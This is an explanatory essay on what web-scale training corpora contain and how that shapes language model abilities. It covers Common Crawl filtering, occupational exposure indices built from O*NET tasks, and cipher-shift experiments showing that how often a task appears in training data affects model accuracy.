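# What internet text teaches and what it leaves out: training data and the tasks people care about

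## What a language model is trained on, and what it means to cover a task

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible continuation is. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both run on language models. The program works in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. It writes by choosing a likely next token, adding it to the text and calculating again. During training, the model learns the rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry from a huge collection of text, or corpus, which developers gather mostly from the internet. People have put some of their work online almost completely, some only as finished results and some hardly at all, which raises the question of whether the abilities of language models follow the same pattern.

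### From predicting text to doing tasks

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. At each point in the corpus, the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. The penalty for that prediction is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the penalty slightly smaller.

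Training a model to predict text partly teaches it to mimic, but some text is hard to predict without the skill that went into writing it. Suppose a page of school arithmetic reads "47 + 38: 7 and 8 make 15, write 5 and carry 1; 4 and 3 and 1 make 8; the answer is 85", and the model has to predict what follows "4 and 3 and 1 make". A model that has learned only that a digit belongs there, and spreads its probability evenly over all ten, incurs a penalty of ln 10, or about 2.3. A model that can add incurs almost none. Memorizing whole sums works while the numbers are small, but there are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, and people have written out only a tiny fraction of those sums. To keep lowering its penalty on such pages, a model eventually needs something that amounts to addition. Training still rewards agreement with the text, whether or not the text is right, and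 how often a kind of sum appears in the corpus also affects how well a model handles it.

A newly pretrained model can reliably do little besides continue text. Baack (2024), in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, a Mozilla Foundation study, notes that such models do not reliably follow instructions and readily reproduce whatever their training data contained. Developers therefore add post-training to prepare the model for use. In one common method, workers write example answers to sample questions and rank several of the model's responses. The developer then adjusts the model to produce responses more like the highly ranked ones. OpenAI used this method to turn its GPT-3 model into ChatGPT.

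Learning from rankings is one form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a score for each attempt determines how its parameters change. A computer can also produce the score, for example by testing a program that the model wrote. A model that practices against automatic scores can improve beyond the examples in its corpus. It needs to succeed occasionally at the start, or there is nothing to reward, and those early successes usually come from pretraining.

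### What a web corpus holds and what falls out of it

Much of the text used in pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Baack counted 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 used a filtered version of the archive. More than 80% of the tokens in GPT-3's corpus came from Common Crawl.

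Common Crawl's archive is a sample of the web. Its main crawl engineer told Baack that the idea of an archive of the entire web is "absolutely not true". Links largely determine which pages enter the sample. Common Crawl keeps a database of known addresses (about 25 billion in August 2023) and scores each web domain by how few links separate it from all the others. Each crawl includes more pages from domains with high scores. In 2023 each monthly crawl captured three to five billion pages, and earlier crawls had already fetched about half of them. The crawler doesn't find pages that no crawled page links to. Site owners can also block it, as *The New York Times* and Facebook do for most or all of their content. The crawler runs from the United States, which tilts the sample toward English, and it usually saves a page's code and text without the images.

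Developers then have to extract readable text from each page's code, and information that is plentiful online can be mostly lost at this step. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three widely used extraction tools on the same pages and put the output through the same filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one tool, 61% passed with only one. Tables were damaged most, because jusText generally deletes them and trafilatura can lose the contents of their cells. On a test of questions about tables, models trained partly on pages with tables scored 11.9 when the best tool had extracted the text, compared with 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText.

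Filtering removes far more. Typical filters drop duplicates, pages in unwanted languages, pages with blocked words, and pages that a classifier rates as poor. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open corpus of roughly a trillion tokens, were duplicates. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) started with 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text and had 200 billion, about an eighth, left after rule-based filtering and the removal of duplicates.

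They then sorted the remaining pages by topic and format. A large language model labeled sample pages with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, and a small classifier trained on those labels then labeled the whole corpus. On pages where the large model was confident, the classifier matched its topic label about 93% of the time and its format label about 92% of the time, so the shares below are good estimates rather than exact counts. Entertainment was the largest topic, with 8.1% of tokens, followed by politics (7.9%), finance and business (7.5%), sports and fitness (7.3%) and health (6.5%). Software development had a little over 2%. Manufacturing, mining, agriculture, construction and utilities shared a single category, which had 1.7%. By format, personal blogs made up 22.9% and product pages 11.5%, while tutorials made up 3.6% and technical documentation 0.6%.

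Few developers would train on that mixture as it is, and many apply a further quality filter. The choice of filter changes the proportions a good deal. The table gives shares for some of the topics before and after two filters. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that resemble educational material, and DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference set of mostly conversations with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model.

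| Topic | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Finance and business | 7.5% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9% | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Food and dining | 3.6% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Industrial | 1.7% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

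Both filters cut home and hobbies by about half or more, and both cut food and dining. Practical household knowledge therefore makes up a smaller share of a filtered corpus than of the web it came from. A small share can still be a lot of text, since 1.4% of 200 billion tokens is about two billion words.

### Books, code and undisclosed mixtures

Developers train language models on source code and books as well as web pages. They add so much code that its share of web pages badly understates its share of the training data. The Stack, an open collection of code, holds more than 1.5 trillion tokens by Elazar and colleagues' count, several times the size of the whole corpus that Wettig's group sorted. Some books are also very long. The longest document in two of the older open corpora is a complete encyclopedia of the social sciences, at 28 million tokens.

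Nobody outside the companies knows the proportions for the leading commercial models. Since August 2025, European Union law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the authorities began enforcing the rule in August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets only a minimal baseline for these summaries and puts every corpus above 10 trillion tokens in the same size band. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), an Irish research group, grades the summaries from A+ to F. Its running list of 80 summaries, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. According to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most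 developers name Common Crawl without giving the version, and none of those AIAL had assessed by August 2026 listed the sites they crawled.

The summaries do list the kinds of material used. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists text and images: web pages, code, licensed data, text from "acquired physical texts" (presumably scanned books), conversations from users who allow it, and synthetic data (material generated by other models). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds more than a million hours each of audio and video. OpenAI also reports that it generates synthetic examples for domains where specialized data is scarce, and that it worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. A company has little reason to pay for such examples if the web already supplies enough of them,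 so this is indirect evidence that the web does not. It also means that companies can fill gaps left by the web with other training data.

### Four kinds of record

A corpus can "cover" a task in several senses, depending on what kind of record it holds. A description is text about the task. A record of results contains the task's finished products, while a record of process contains the steps someone took, including mistakes. Manual work also involves forces and movements, which a physical record would have to capture as they change over time.

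Bread recipes are descriptions of baking, and the web has a vast number of them. The scheme of Wettig and colleagues classifies recipes as food and dining by topic and as tutorials by format. From enough recipes, a model can learn the usual ratio of water to flour, the order of the steps and the oven temperature, and readers' comments add a good deal about what goes wrong. But a recipe also tells the baker to knead until the dough is smooth and elastic. A reader who has handled dough knows what to feel for, while a model trained only on text connects "elastic" to other words, such as "stretchy" and "springs back". Whether that is enough depends on what one wants the model to do.

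A photograph of the loaf shows the color of the crust and the size of the holes in the crumb more exactly than most writers could describe them. But it is a poor guide to how the baker made the loaf, since old yeast, a short rise or a cold kitchen may each produce a dense loaf, and the photographs would look much alike. A text-only corpus leaves out the photograph anyway and keeps at most its caption.

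Kitchen video comes closer to recording the process of baking. It shows how the baker folds the dough, how long the kneading lasts and when the baker reaches for more flour. Editing can remove some of this, and published videos tend to skip the waiting and the failed loaves. How much reaches a model also depends on how the developer processes the file. OpenAI states that it represents its audiovisual material partly through transcripts, captions and metadata. A model that receives only the transcript of a baking video gets another description of the process in words.

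An experienced baker also judges dough by feel, noticing how much it sticks and how hard it pushes back when pressed, and adds a little water or stops. This is tacit knowledge, skill that people have but cannot fully put into words. A camera misses most of it because two doughs can look the same but feel different. Recording it would take sensors on a glove or a robot's hand that log pressure and position many times a second, and bakers do not upload such logs. The European template has a line for kinds of data other than text, images, audio and video, and both OpenAI and Anthropic mark it as not applicable.

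Coverage depends on both the record and the task, so the physical record is not always the best of these. Someone who wants to replace fresh yeast with dried yeast needs only a description. In the worked sum, the written steps are the whole process. But a robot that has to knead needs data on how hard to press, and a corpus that covers advice about bread thoroughly can contain almost none.

### Does the record explain the ability?

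For any task, we can ask what the record contains, what models can do, and whether the first explains the second. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, supplies a long list of tasks to ask about. Exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job's work AI could do or speed up, give a rough indication of what models can do. The last question is difficult because a match between record and ability doesn't show how much of the ability comes from the record. Programming is well recorded and models are good at it, but computers can also test programs automatically, which suits reinforcement learning, and companies have strong commercial reasons to work on it.

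A cleaner test changes the text and holds everything else fixed. Wettig and colleagues drew 29 billion tokens from their corpus in different proportions and trained an otherwise identical model, with about 1.4 billion parameters, on each draw. The model trained on the corpus's own proportions scored 30.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing yields 25%, and 57.5% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene. A draw weighted heavily toward science and academic writing raised the MMLU score to 33.2% but lowered the HellaSwag score to 54.1%. Another draw, weighted toward tutorials and pages on home and hobbies, raised HellaSwag to 61.4% and left MMLU almost unchanged at 30.2%. The choice of text therefore affected the two abilities differently. However, the gains are only a few points in a very small model, and all the models learned from written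 descriptions alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain from a record of process or of touch.

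## The list of all US job tasks: how much of it has text behind it

Two multiple-choice tests cover very little of what people want from a model. For a longer list, researchers turn to O*NET, the Department of Labor's database. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks there. Each task is a short statement tied to one occupation. Software developers have 17 tasks, including modifying existing software to fix errors, and the tasks for restaurant hosts include taking reservations. O*NET groups similar tasks from different occupations into 2,087 "detailed work activities", such as "Maintain medical records". The totals vary slightly between studies because the department revises the list and some occupations lack data that researchers need.

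Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, point out that the O*NET task list describes American jobs, can lag behind current practice and leaves out housework and volunteering. They also think it very likely that the training data of GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they worked with, included O*NET itself. If so, the data contained at least one sentence naming each task, but such a sentence teaches almost nothing about how to do the task. Finding out what else a corpus holds about each task is harder, and researchers have mostly approached it indirectly, by having language models rate each task statement.

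### The starting point: time saved

Most of this work builds on a measure that Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in *Science* in 2024. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) describe it in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* A task is labeled E1 if a language model alone could cut the time it takes by at least half without loss of quality, E2 if that would require extra software built on top of the model, and E0 otherwise. The most widely cited version of the score, β, counts E1 as 1, E2 as 0.5 and E0 as 0. GPT-4 and human annotators each produced a set of labels. The labels are based on time saved, so they don't show where the model's ability came from.

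### Schaal's rating of digital examples

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, made the supply of data one of four separate ratings. The aim was a score that would not go out of date with each new model, and the theory behind it is Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what people find easy is hard for machines. Three models (OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) gave each task 0, 1 or 2 on every factor, with 2 always meaning easier to automate:

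- Performance variance (PV) is high when trained workers differ a lot in how well they do the task. Schaal takes this as a sign that evolution has not already tuned people for it.
- Data abundance (DA) is high when many digital examples exist.
- Tacit knowledge (TK) gets a 2 when the task needs little of it.
- The algorithmic gap (AG) gets a 2 when the human brain has little advantage, which mostly means that the task involves no handling of objects, rich sensory input or social judgment.

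An occupation's score is the weighted average of its tasks:

*E* = Σ *w* × (PV + DA + TK + AG)/4 ÷ Σ *w*

The weight *w* is 2 for tasks that the database marks as core to the occupation and 1 for the rest. For example, a core task with ratings of 2, 2, 0 and 2 scores 1.5. If the occupation's only other task is not core and scores 0.5, the occupation scores (2 × 1.5 + 0.5)/3, or about 1.17.

To show the models what the data ratings mean, Schaal wrote three sample answers into the instructions.

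| Task | Data rating | Schaal's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Debug software code and fix errors | 2 | Billions of examples on GitHub, Stack Overflow and programming forums |
| Collaborate with software architects and others to understand requirements | 1 | Some requirements documents exist in digital form |
| Adjust industrial machinery by feel and sound | 0 | Little beyond basic manuals |

The samples are Schaal's own judgments, so they only illustrate the scale and are not results. They also involve different kinds of record. A forum thread about a bug often preserves the process, including the fixes that failed. A requirements document is the result of meetings that probably nobody transcribed, and a machine manual is a description. Schaal's instructions put tutorials, examples and records on a single scale, so a 2 could mean that the web has records of people doing the task or only plenty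 of advice about it. Baking bread, for example, could get a 2 from recipes alone.

Online merchants, logistics analysts and graphic designers ranked among the most exposed occupations, and riggers, power-line installers and quarry rock splitters among the least. Across occupations, the index correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou's measure. Because the two sets of instructions differ completely, Schaal takes this correlation as support for using models as raters.

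The 0.72 is for the average of all four factors, but a regression in the same paper is more informative about data. With eight other measures of automation and routine work held constant, going from no exposure to full exposure on Eloundou's β is associated with a data rating 0.74 points higher and an algorithmic-gap rating 1.06 points higher. So Eloundou's measure seems to track whether a task needs a body and human senses at least as closely as it tracks the supply of examples.

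### Learning by practice instead

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink studied where reinforcement learning (RL) would work. Their RL Feasibility Index rates how easily a developer could build a software environment in which a model practices a given task. They instruct the rater, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, to assume a learner that already has a broad grasp of language, code and general knowledge. The index therefore assumes pretraining and estimates what practice could add.

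The rater first decides whether a task requires substantial physical interaction with the world. If it does, the task fails this "physical gate" and scores zero. Of 17,893 scored tasks, 43.9% failed. The other 10,045 received a score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions.

| Dimension | What a high score means | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | A program can check the result | 5.2 |
| Simulability | A computer can cheaply reproduce the work setting | 5.6 |
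| Observability | The relevant information exists in digital form | 5.8 |
| Variability | One instance of the task is much like the next | 4.4 |
| Decision depth | The task takes few decisions in sequence | 5.4 |
| Feedback | Signals about performance come often and in detail | 5.9 |
| Tool access | Software can operate the tools directly | 6.6 |
| Output | The task leaves a product that someone can grade on its own | 6.6 |

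A task's index is (*S* − 1)/9 × 100, where *S* is its average score over the eight, so all ones give 0 and all tens give 100. Tasks that passed the gate averaged 52. Occupation scores weight each task by its importance to the job. Data entry keyers scored highest (76.1), followed by proofreaders (75.5), payroll clerks (75.2) and order clerks (74.3). Forty-seven occupations scored zero, including dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeeping cleaners. Those zeros follow from the decision to consider only training in software, and they don't show that a robot could never learn to wash dishes.

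A task that fails the gate can still have text behind it. Cooking and home repair need hands, for example, but the web describes both at length. The 43.9% is roughly the share of task statements that would call for a physical record as well as a written one. It comes from one model's classifications, though two other models gave the same result on about 94% to 95% of tasks.

The gate also accounts for much of the agreement between indices. Over all tasks, the RL index and Eloundou's β have a correlation of 0.912 across occupations. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks that pass the gate, the correlation fell to 0.379, and with the human annotators' version of β it was slightly negative (−0.102). Both measures score stonemasons low and clerks higher, but they agree much less on which desk work a model will do well.

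Some of the disagreements help separate what models can learn from text from what they can learn through practice. Power plant operators and railroad conductors score low on β and high on the RL index. Their work involves little writing, but instruments quickly show whether an action worked, and a computer can simulate much of the setting. If models become good at such work, web text will not explain it well. Among tasks that pass the gate, the tasks of editors, writers and physicists show the opposite pattern, since a model can save them time but their output is hard to check automatically. All of these scores rest on a rater's judgment of task statements, and nobody built the training environments to test them.

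### What a simulated worker gains, and what people use

Wan and colleagues wanted estimates for the whole economy, because existing tests concentrate on coding and mathematics, and even GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, covers only 44 occupations. They had a language model play a worker with access to a chatbot. The simulated worker broke a task into steps, estimated how long each step would take, and estimated how much of that time the chatbot would save. The researchers ran this three times per task and took the median.

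An older method, in which a model picks a label from a fixed scheme, estimated a saving of 80–100% for the restaurant host's reservations. The simulated host listed steps such as updating the waitlist and calling people when a table opens. A chatbot with no connection to the restaurant's systems helps little with those steps, so the estimate dropped to 0–25%.

In 46.6% of the 857 occupations, the simulation estimated substantial time savings (at least a quarter) on at least half of the tasks. The older method gave 68.7%. The lower figure is easier to examine because each estimate comes with its steps, but it still rests on a model's account of a job, not on measured times. It also concerns chatbots, so it leaves out much of the time that systems able to operate other software might save.

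The team then compared the estimates with Anthropic's figures on how people use Claude. Of 7,159 tasks with substantial predicted savings, 79.4% had little or no recorded use, meaning less than 0.0025% of work-related traffic on Claude's website. Of the 2,017 tasks above that threshold, 73.3% had substantial predicted savings. The low use could be due to slow adoption, overoptimistic estimates, or people using other products.

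Physical interaction was the most common reason for a low estimate. Real-time monitoring, live contact with people, privacy rules and proprietary systems accounted for many of the others. Privacy rules and proprietary systems also affect training data, because they can keep almost all of a task's text out of a web corpus. A web crawler cannot reach a clinic's patient notes or a wholesaler's order history, even though both often contain a lot of text.

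Tomlinson and colleagues took about 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from January to September 2024 and had GPT-4o match each one to work activities, separating what the user wanted from what the chatbot did. An occupation scores high if its activities appear often enough in the conversations, Copilot usually completes them, and it can handle a good part of each. Media and communication workers averaged 0.38, and forest and conservation workers averaged 0.03. The scores have a correlation of 0.73 with Eloundou's predictions, so what people used a chatbot for in 2024 broadly resembled what raters had expected.

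Chatbot usage depends on who the users are. Claude's users lean toward coding and mathematics, while ChatGPT's users lean toward writing. Someone repairing a boiler may also ask Copilot about an error code, and that counts toward repair work even though the chatbot supplied only a description.

### Models as raters

All of these studies rely on language models at some step, and the models don't always agree. In Schaal's index, o4-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with Claude's but only 0.60 with Gemini's. Gemini also returned usable ratings for only about 60% of tasks, and it rated nearly every job with "technician" in the title as highly exposed, including pharmacy and forest technicians. That is probably why pharmacy technicians are among the five most exposed occupations in the index.

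Newer models still disagree about which tasks are exposed. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink cite a replication by Yin and colleagues, who applied Eloundou's scheme with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Pairs of models agreed on 57% to 73% of labels, and average exposure ranged from 0.14 to 0.51 across models. The RL index was far more consistent, with correlations of about 0.97 between three models' occupation scores, possibly because its instructions are detailed. But models trained on similar text can also agree because they make the same mistakes.

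Even a single model's ratings can be inconsistent. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi changed only the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and more than 20% of the labels changed. When they supplied news articles, research abstracts and facts about working conditions, fewer than 1.6% of the labels changed, and the scores generally fell. But articles were scarce for many physical occupations, so the models still relied more on their training for those. This makes it harder to use ratings as a guide to the written record, because models that learned about jobs from text probably know least about the jobs with the least text.

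Human judgment is not a firm standard either. Tomlinson and colleagues measured agreement on which work activities matched Copilot conversations, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was about 0.51 between two people and about 0.40 between a person and the model. It was limited partly because the activities overlap.

### Tasks, hours and wages

Suppose an occupation has ten tasks, and a model could speed up six of them, all paperwork that together takes one hour of an eight-hour day. The occupation is 60% exposed by task count but about 12% by time. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink weight tasks by importance, which barely changes their occupation scores and doesn't account for time, since an important task can be brief. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026), by Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, instead estimates hours from workers' survey answers about how often they do each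 task.

The same paper shows that the results depend heavily on giving half a point to E2 tasks, which would need extra software. With Eloundou's labels and the usual half point, 36.2 million American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. Giving E2 tasks no points lowers that number to 5.5 million, and giving them a full point raises it to 74.1 million. Evidence about models can't settle which weight to use, because the choice is about how much credit to give software that hasn't been built yet.

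A share of occupations can differ from the share of workers in them, because some occupations employ millions of people and others a few hundred. On Eloundou's scores, exposed work also makes up a larger share of total pay than of workers, because the highest-paid fifth of workers averages 0.498 and the lowest-paid fifth 0.177. By contrast, the usage scores of Tomlinson and colleagues hardly rise with wages (a correlation of 0.13). They suspect that some earlier studies found a stronger link partly because those studies gave small and large occupations equal weight.

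Agreement between Eloundou's labels and actual usage is partly built into one of Anthropic's published usage measures. Mouchel and colleagues note that this measure sets a task to zero if the labels rate it as unexposed, however often people bring it to Claude. Among the remaining tasks, they took pairs in which Claude users did one task and not the other. Eloundou's score favored the task users did only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score has just two possible values among these tasks, which limits how well it could do. Averaged ratings from seven newer models did better, at 64% to 67%.

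### Counting documents

None of these scores comes from counting documents in a training corpus. Schaal's data rating is a model's guess about what exists online. Mouchel and colleagues retrieved at most five passages per task, mainly from articles about AI and employment, which contain little about how people do the work. The web topics that Wettig's group labeled are too broad, since one covers everything from farming to construction.

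The other half of the study by Wan and colleagues suggests how one might do such a count. They started with 4.5 million public chatbot conversations, used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find those closest to each task, and had language models discard the false matches. In a sample of 50 matches they checked by hand, 91% were correct. The search found at least 50 usable work queries for 143 of the 2,087 work activities, or 6.9%. They estimated that a much broader and deeper search would have found enough for 806, at about 300 times the cost.

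Questions to chatbots are not a training corpus, but the same procedure could be run on web pages. The gap between 143 and 806 suggests that a low count may only mean the search was shallow. Anyone counting pages would also have to sort them by kind, because a search for roofing would bring up advertisements for roofers, instructions for laying shingles and perhaps a few diaries of an actual job.

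## Common and rare versions of the same puzzle: how frequency in training shapes ability

It is difficult to count how much text a corpus holds about a job task, because people can describe or carry out one task in thousands of wordings. Text about small puzzles is easier to count. In a letter-shift cipher, for example, the writer replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "cat" into "dbu". The procedure is the same for all 25 possible shifts, but people use some far more often than others, and a search of a web corpus shows roughly how often. A model that had learned the general procedure should do about equally well on every shift.

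In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used puzzles like this to look for traces of next-word prediction in how models do other tasks. They predicted that a model would do better on a common task than on a rare one of equal difficulty, and better when the correct answer is likely text. They expected the likelihood of the question's text to have a similar but smaller effect. In most of the puzzles a fixed rule determines the answer, so none of this should matter to a system that simply follows the rule. They tested the June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, so the scores are useful mainly for showing which puzzles the models had trouble with.

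### Ciphers, acronyms and temperatures

The most common shift online is 13, because members of puzzle forums use it to post hints that nobody will read by accident. The only other common shifts in C4, a large web corpus, are 1 and 3, because 1 is the simplest example and Julius Caesar used 3. For each of the 25 shifts, the researchers told each model the shift, showed it a sample sentence with its encoding and asked it to decode 100 sentences from a news site. GPT-4 decoded 82% of them with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and 51% with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with every other shift, including 2% with a shift of 2, even though anyone who can undo a shift of 1 can undo a shift of 2 by doing it twice. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

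Other pairs of tasks had similar gaps. One pair included Pig Latin, a children's code that moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay". The rare version was Boar Etruscan, a code the researchers invented that adds "uv" instead.

| Common version | Rare version | GPT-4, common | GPT-4, rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Decode a shift of 2 | 51% | 2% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Translate into Boar Etruscan | 39% | 13% |
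| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |

Some of the rare versions might simply be harder, most obviously sorting in reverse. Alphabetical order is mentioned 95,942 times in C4 and reverse alphabetical order 629 times, a ratio of about 150 to 1. As a check, McCoy and colleagues also had the models sort numbers. Ascending and descending order have similar counts in C4 (21,562 and 31,378), and GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. Reversing an order was therefore not a problem in itself, at least with numbers. The researchers also tested the two temperature formulas on inputs chosen so that both gave the same answers, and GPT-4 still scored 44% with the common formula and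 0% with the rare one.

Pig Latin allows a finer comparison, because people disagree about which ending to add to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, another open corpus, the researchers found 68 cases where the writer added "way", 46 with "ay", 26 with "yay" and 8 with "hay". GPT-4's accuracy at translating into these variants rose with their frequency, from 23% to 42%, although the variants differ by at most one letter, and only in some words. Frequency made no significant difference to translation back into English, probably because removing an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

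The counts do not fully predict performance. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the type of document may matter, since 13 appears mostly in forum posts, while 1 and 3 appear mostly in texts that explain ciphers. A forum post may contain only the coded hint, whereas an explanation usually puts the plain and coded words side by side and describes the steps. A model may well learn more from one such explanation than from many coded hints, though nobody outside OpenAI knows how often either kind of text appeared in GPT-4's training data.

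Another way to separate a general skill from familiarity is to change the rule of a well-known task. For example, addition in base 9 works as usual except that one carries at nine instead of ten, so 7 + 5 makes 13. But nearly all sums online are in base 10. McCoy and colleagues discuss a study by Wu and colleagues (2023) that compared familiar tasks with altered ones. In one case, the model had to work out what a Python program would do if Python numbered the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. Models did reliably worse under the altered rules.

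These comparisons show which tasks are harder for a model, but they don't set a limit on what it can do. McCoy and colleagues mostly asked models to answer immediately, and they acknowledge that accuracy can rise substantially when a model writes out its steps first.

### Likely and unlikely answers

GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent English. With a shift of 8, it decoded a sentence about there being another reason as "Say what you, think and then be silent." The researchers explain such errors with Bayes' rule:

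*P*(answer | coded text) ∝ *P*(coded text | answer) × *P*(answer)

The last factor is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, ignoring the coded message. If a model decodes perfectly, the first factor on the right is zero for every answer but one, and the last factor makes no difference. If the model is unsure about some letters, several sentences remain possible, and the more ordinary ones have an advantage. McCoy and colleagues argue that a system that has learned to predict text should behave roughly as if it computed these two factors, though they do not claim that a language model actually does so.

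To test this, they made three versions of each news sentence, starting with an original such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For the second version, they replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, which turned the example into a question about dogs climbing a jungle. For the third, they shuffled the words of the second. When GPT-4 decoded text in which each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, its accuracy fell from 51% on the originals to 13% on the shuffled sentences. When it reversed a list of words, its accuracy fell from 97% to 53%. In one decoding error, it changed the unusual name "Annathon" to "Annabeth".

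The effect of an unlikely question was smaller, as predicted. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in the shift-13 code, it got 21% right for likely sentences and 11% for unlikely ones. GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The effect of unlikely answers suggests taking extra care in ordinary use when the correct text is something unusual, such as a rare surname or a contract clause with nonstandard wording.

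### The same puzzles after training for reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same puzzles. On the five pairs they tried, o1 did about as well on the rare version as on the common one. For example, it formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%.

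Scores that close to perfect can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the puzzles harder. They had o1 sort lists in which every word began with *i*, so it had to compare later letters. It did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. For the ciphers, they compared a shift of 13 with a shift of 12. o1 did about equally well with both on ordinary sentences, but better with 13 when the sentences were unlikely. In the cipher tests that varied only the sentences, its accuracy ranged from 92% on the most likely sentences to 47% on the least likely.

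OpenAI hides o1's reasoning but reports its length in tokens. McCoy and colleagues found that o1 used far more tokens for the rare cipher and for second-letter acronyms than for the common versions, even where accuracy was nearly the same. Token counts were similar for the other three pairs. The rare version of a task can therefore take more work even when the model gets it right.

A plausible explanation is that o1 could solve the puzzle in small, familiar steps, and that reinforcement learning had rewarded this way of working. This is more likely than a sudden increase in shift-12 ciphers on the web, but OpenAI has not disclosed enough about o1's training to confirm it. McCoy and colleagues also suggest letting models run code, which would help more because a short program decodes every shift equally well. Models have improved a great deal since o1, so a gap between common and rare versions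 would probably appear only on much harder puzzles.

### How many skills a model learns from a corpus

The simplest theory of why more data and larger models bring new abilities starts from frequency. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text draws on a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it. In the basic version, each training example calls for one skill at most, and the share of examples that call for skill *k*, counting from the most common, is

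*p*ₖ = *k*^−(*a*+1) / ζ(*a*+1)

Here *a* is a positive number that sets how quickly frequency falls off, and ζ(*a*+1) is the sum of *k*^−(*a*+1) over all skills, which makes the shares add up to 1.

Now suppose the model learns a skill once the corpus contains τ examples of it, and not before. A corpus of *D* examples contains about *D* × *p*ₖ examples of skill *k*. The last skill the model learns, number *n*, is the one for which *D* × *p*ₙ = τ. Solving for *n* gives

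*n* = (*D* / (τ ζ(*a*+1)))^(1/(*a*+1))

The model still does badly on examples that call for any skill after number *n*. Adding up their shares gives approximately

*n*^−*a* / (*a* ζ(*a*+1))

Since *n* grows as *D*^(1/(*a*+1)), this remaining error shrinks as *D*^(−*a*/(*a*+1)).

We can set *a* = 1 and τ = 100 to keep the arithmetic easy. Because ζ(2) is about 1.645, about 61% of examples require the most common skill and 0.6% require the tenth most common.

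| Examples in the corpus | Skills learned | Examples that need an unlearned skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 77 | 0.78% |
| 100 million | 779 | 0.078% |
| 10 billion | 7,796 | 0.0078% |

Each row has 100 times as much data as the one before, ten times as many skills and a tenth of the error.

More data seems to help much less with language. Michaud and colleagues found that in Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes, the prediction penalty fell with size at a rate that implies an *a* of about 0.083. With that value, a model trained on ten times as much data learns about 8.4 times as many skills, but its remaining error falls by only about 16% because each new skill is so rarely needed to predict text. Halving the error would take about 8,500 times as much data.

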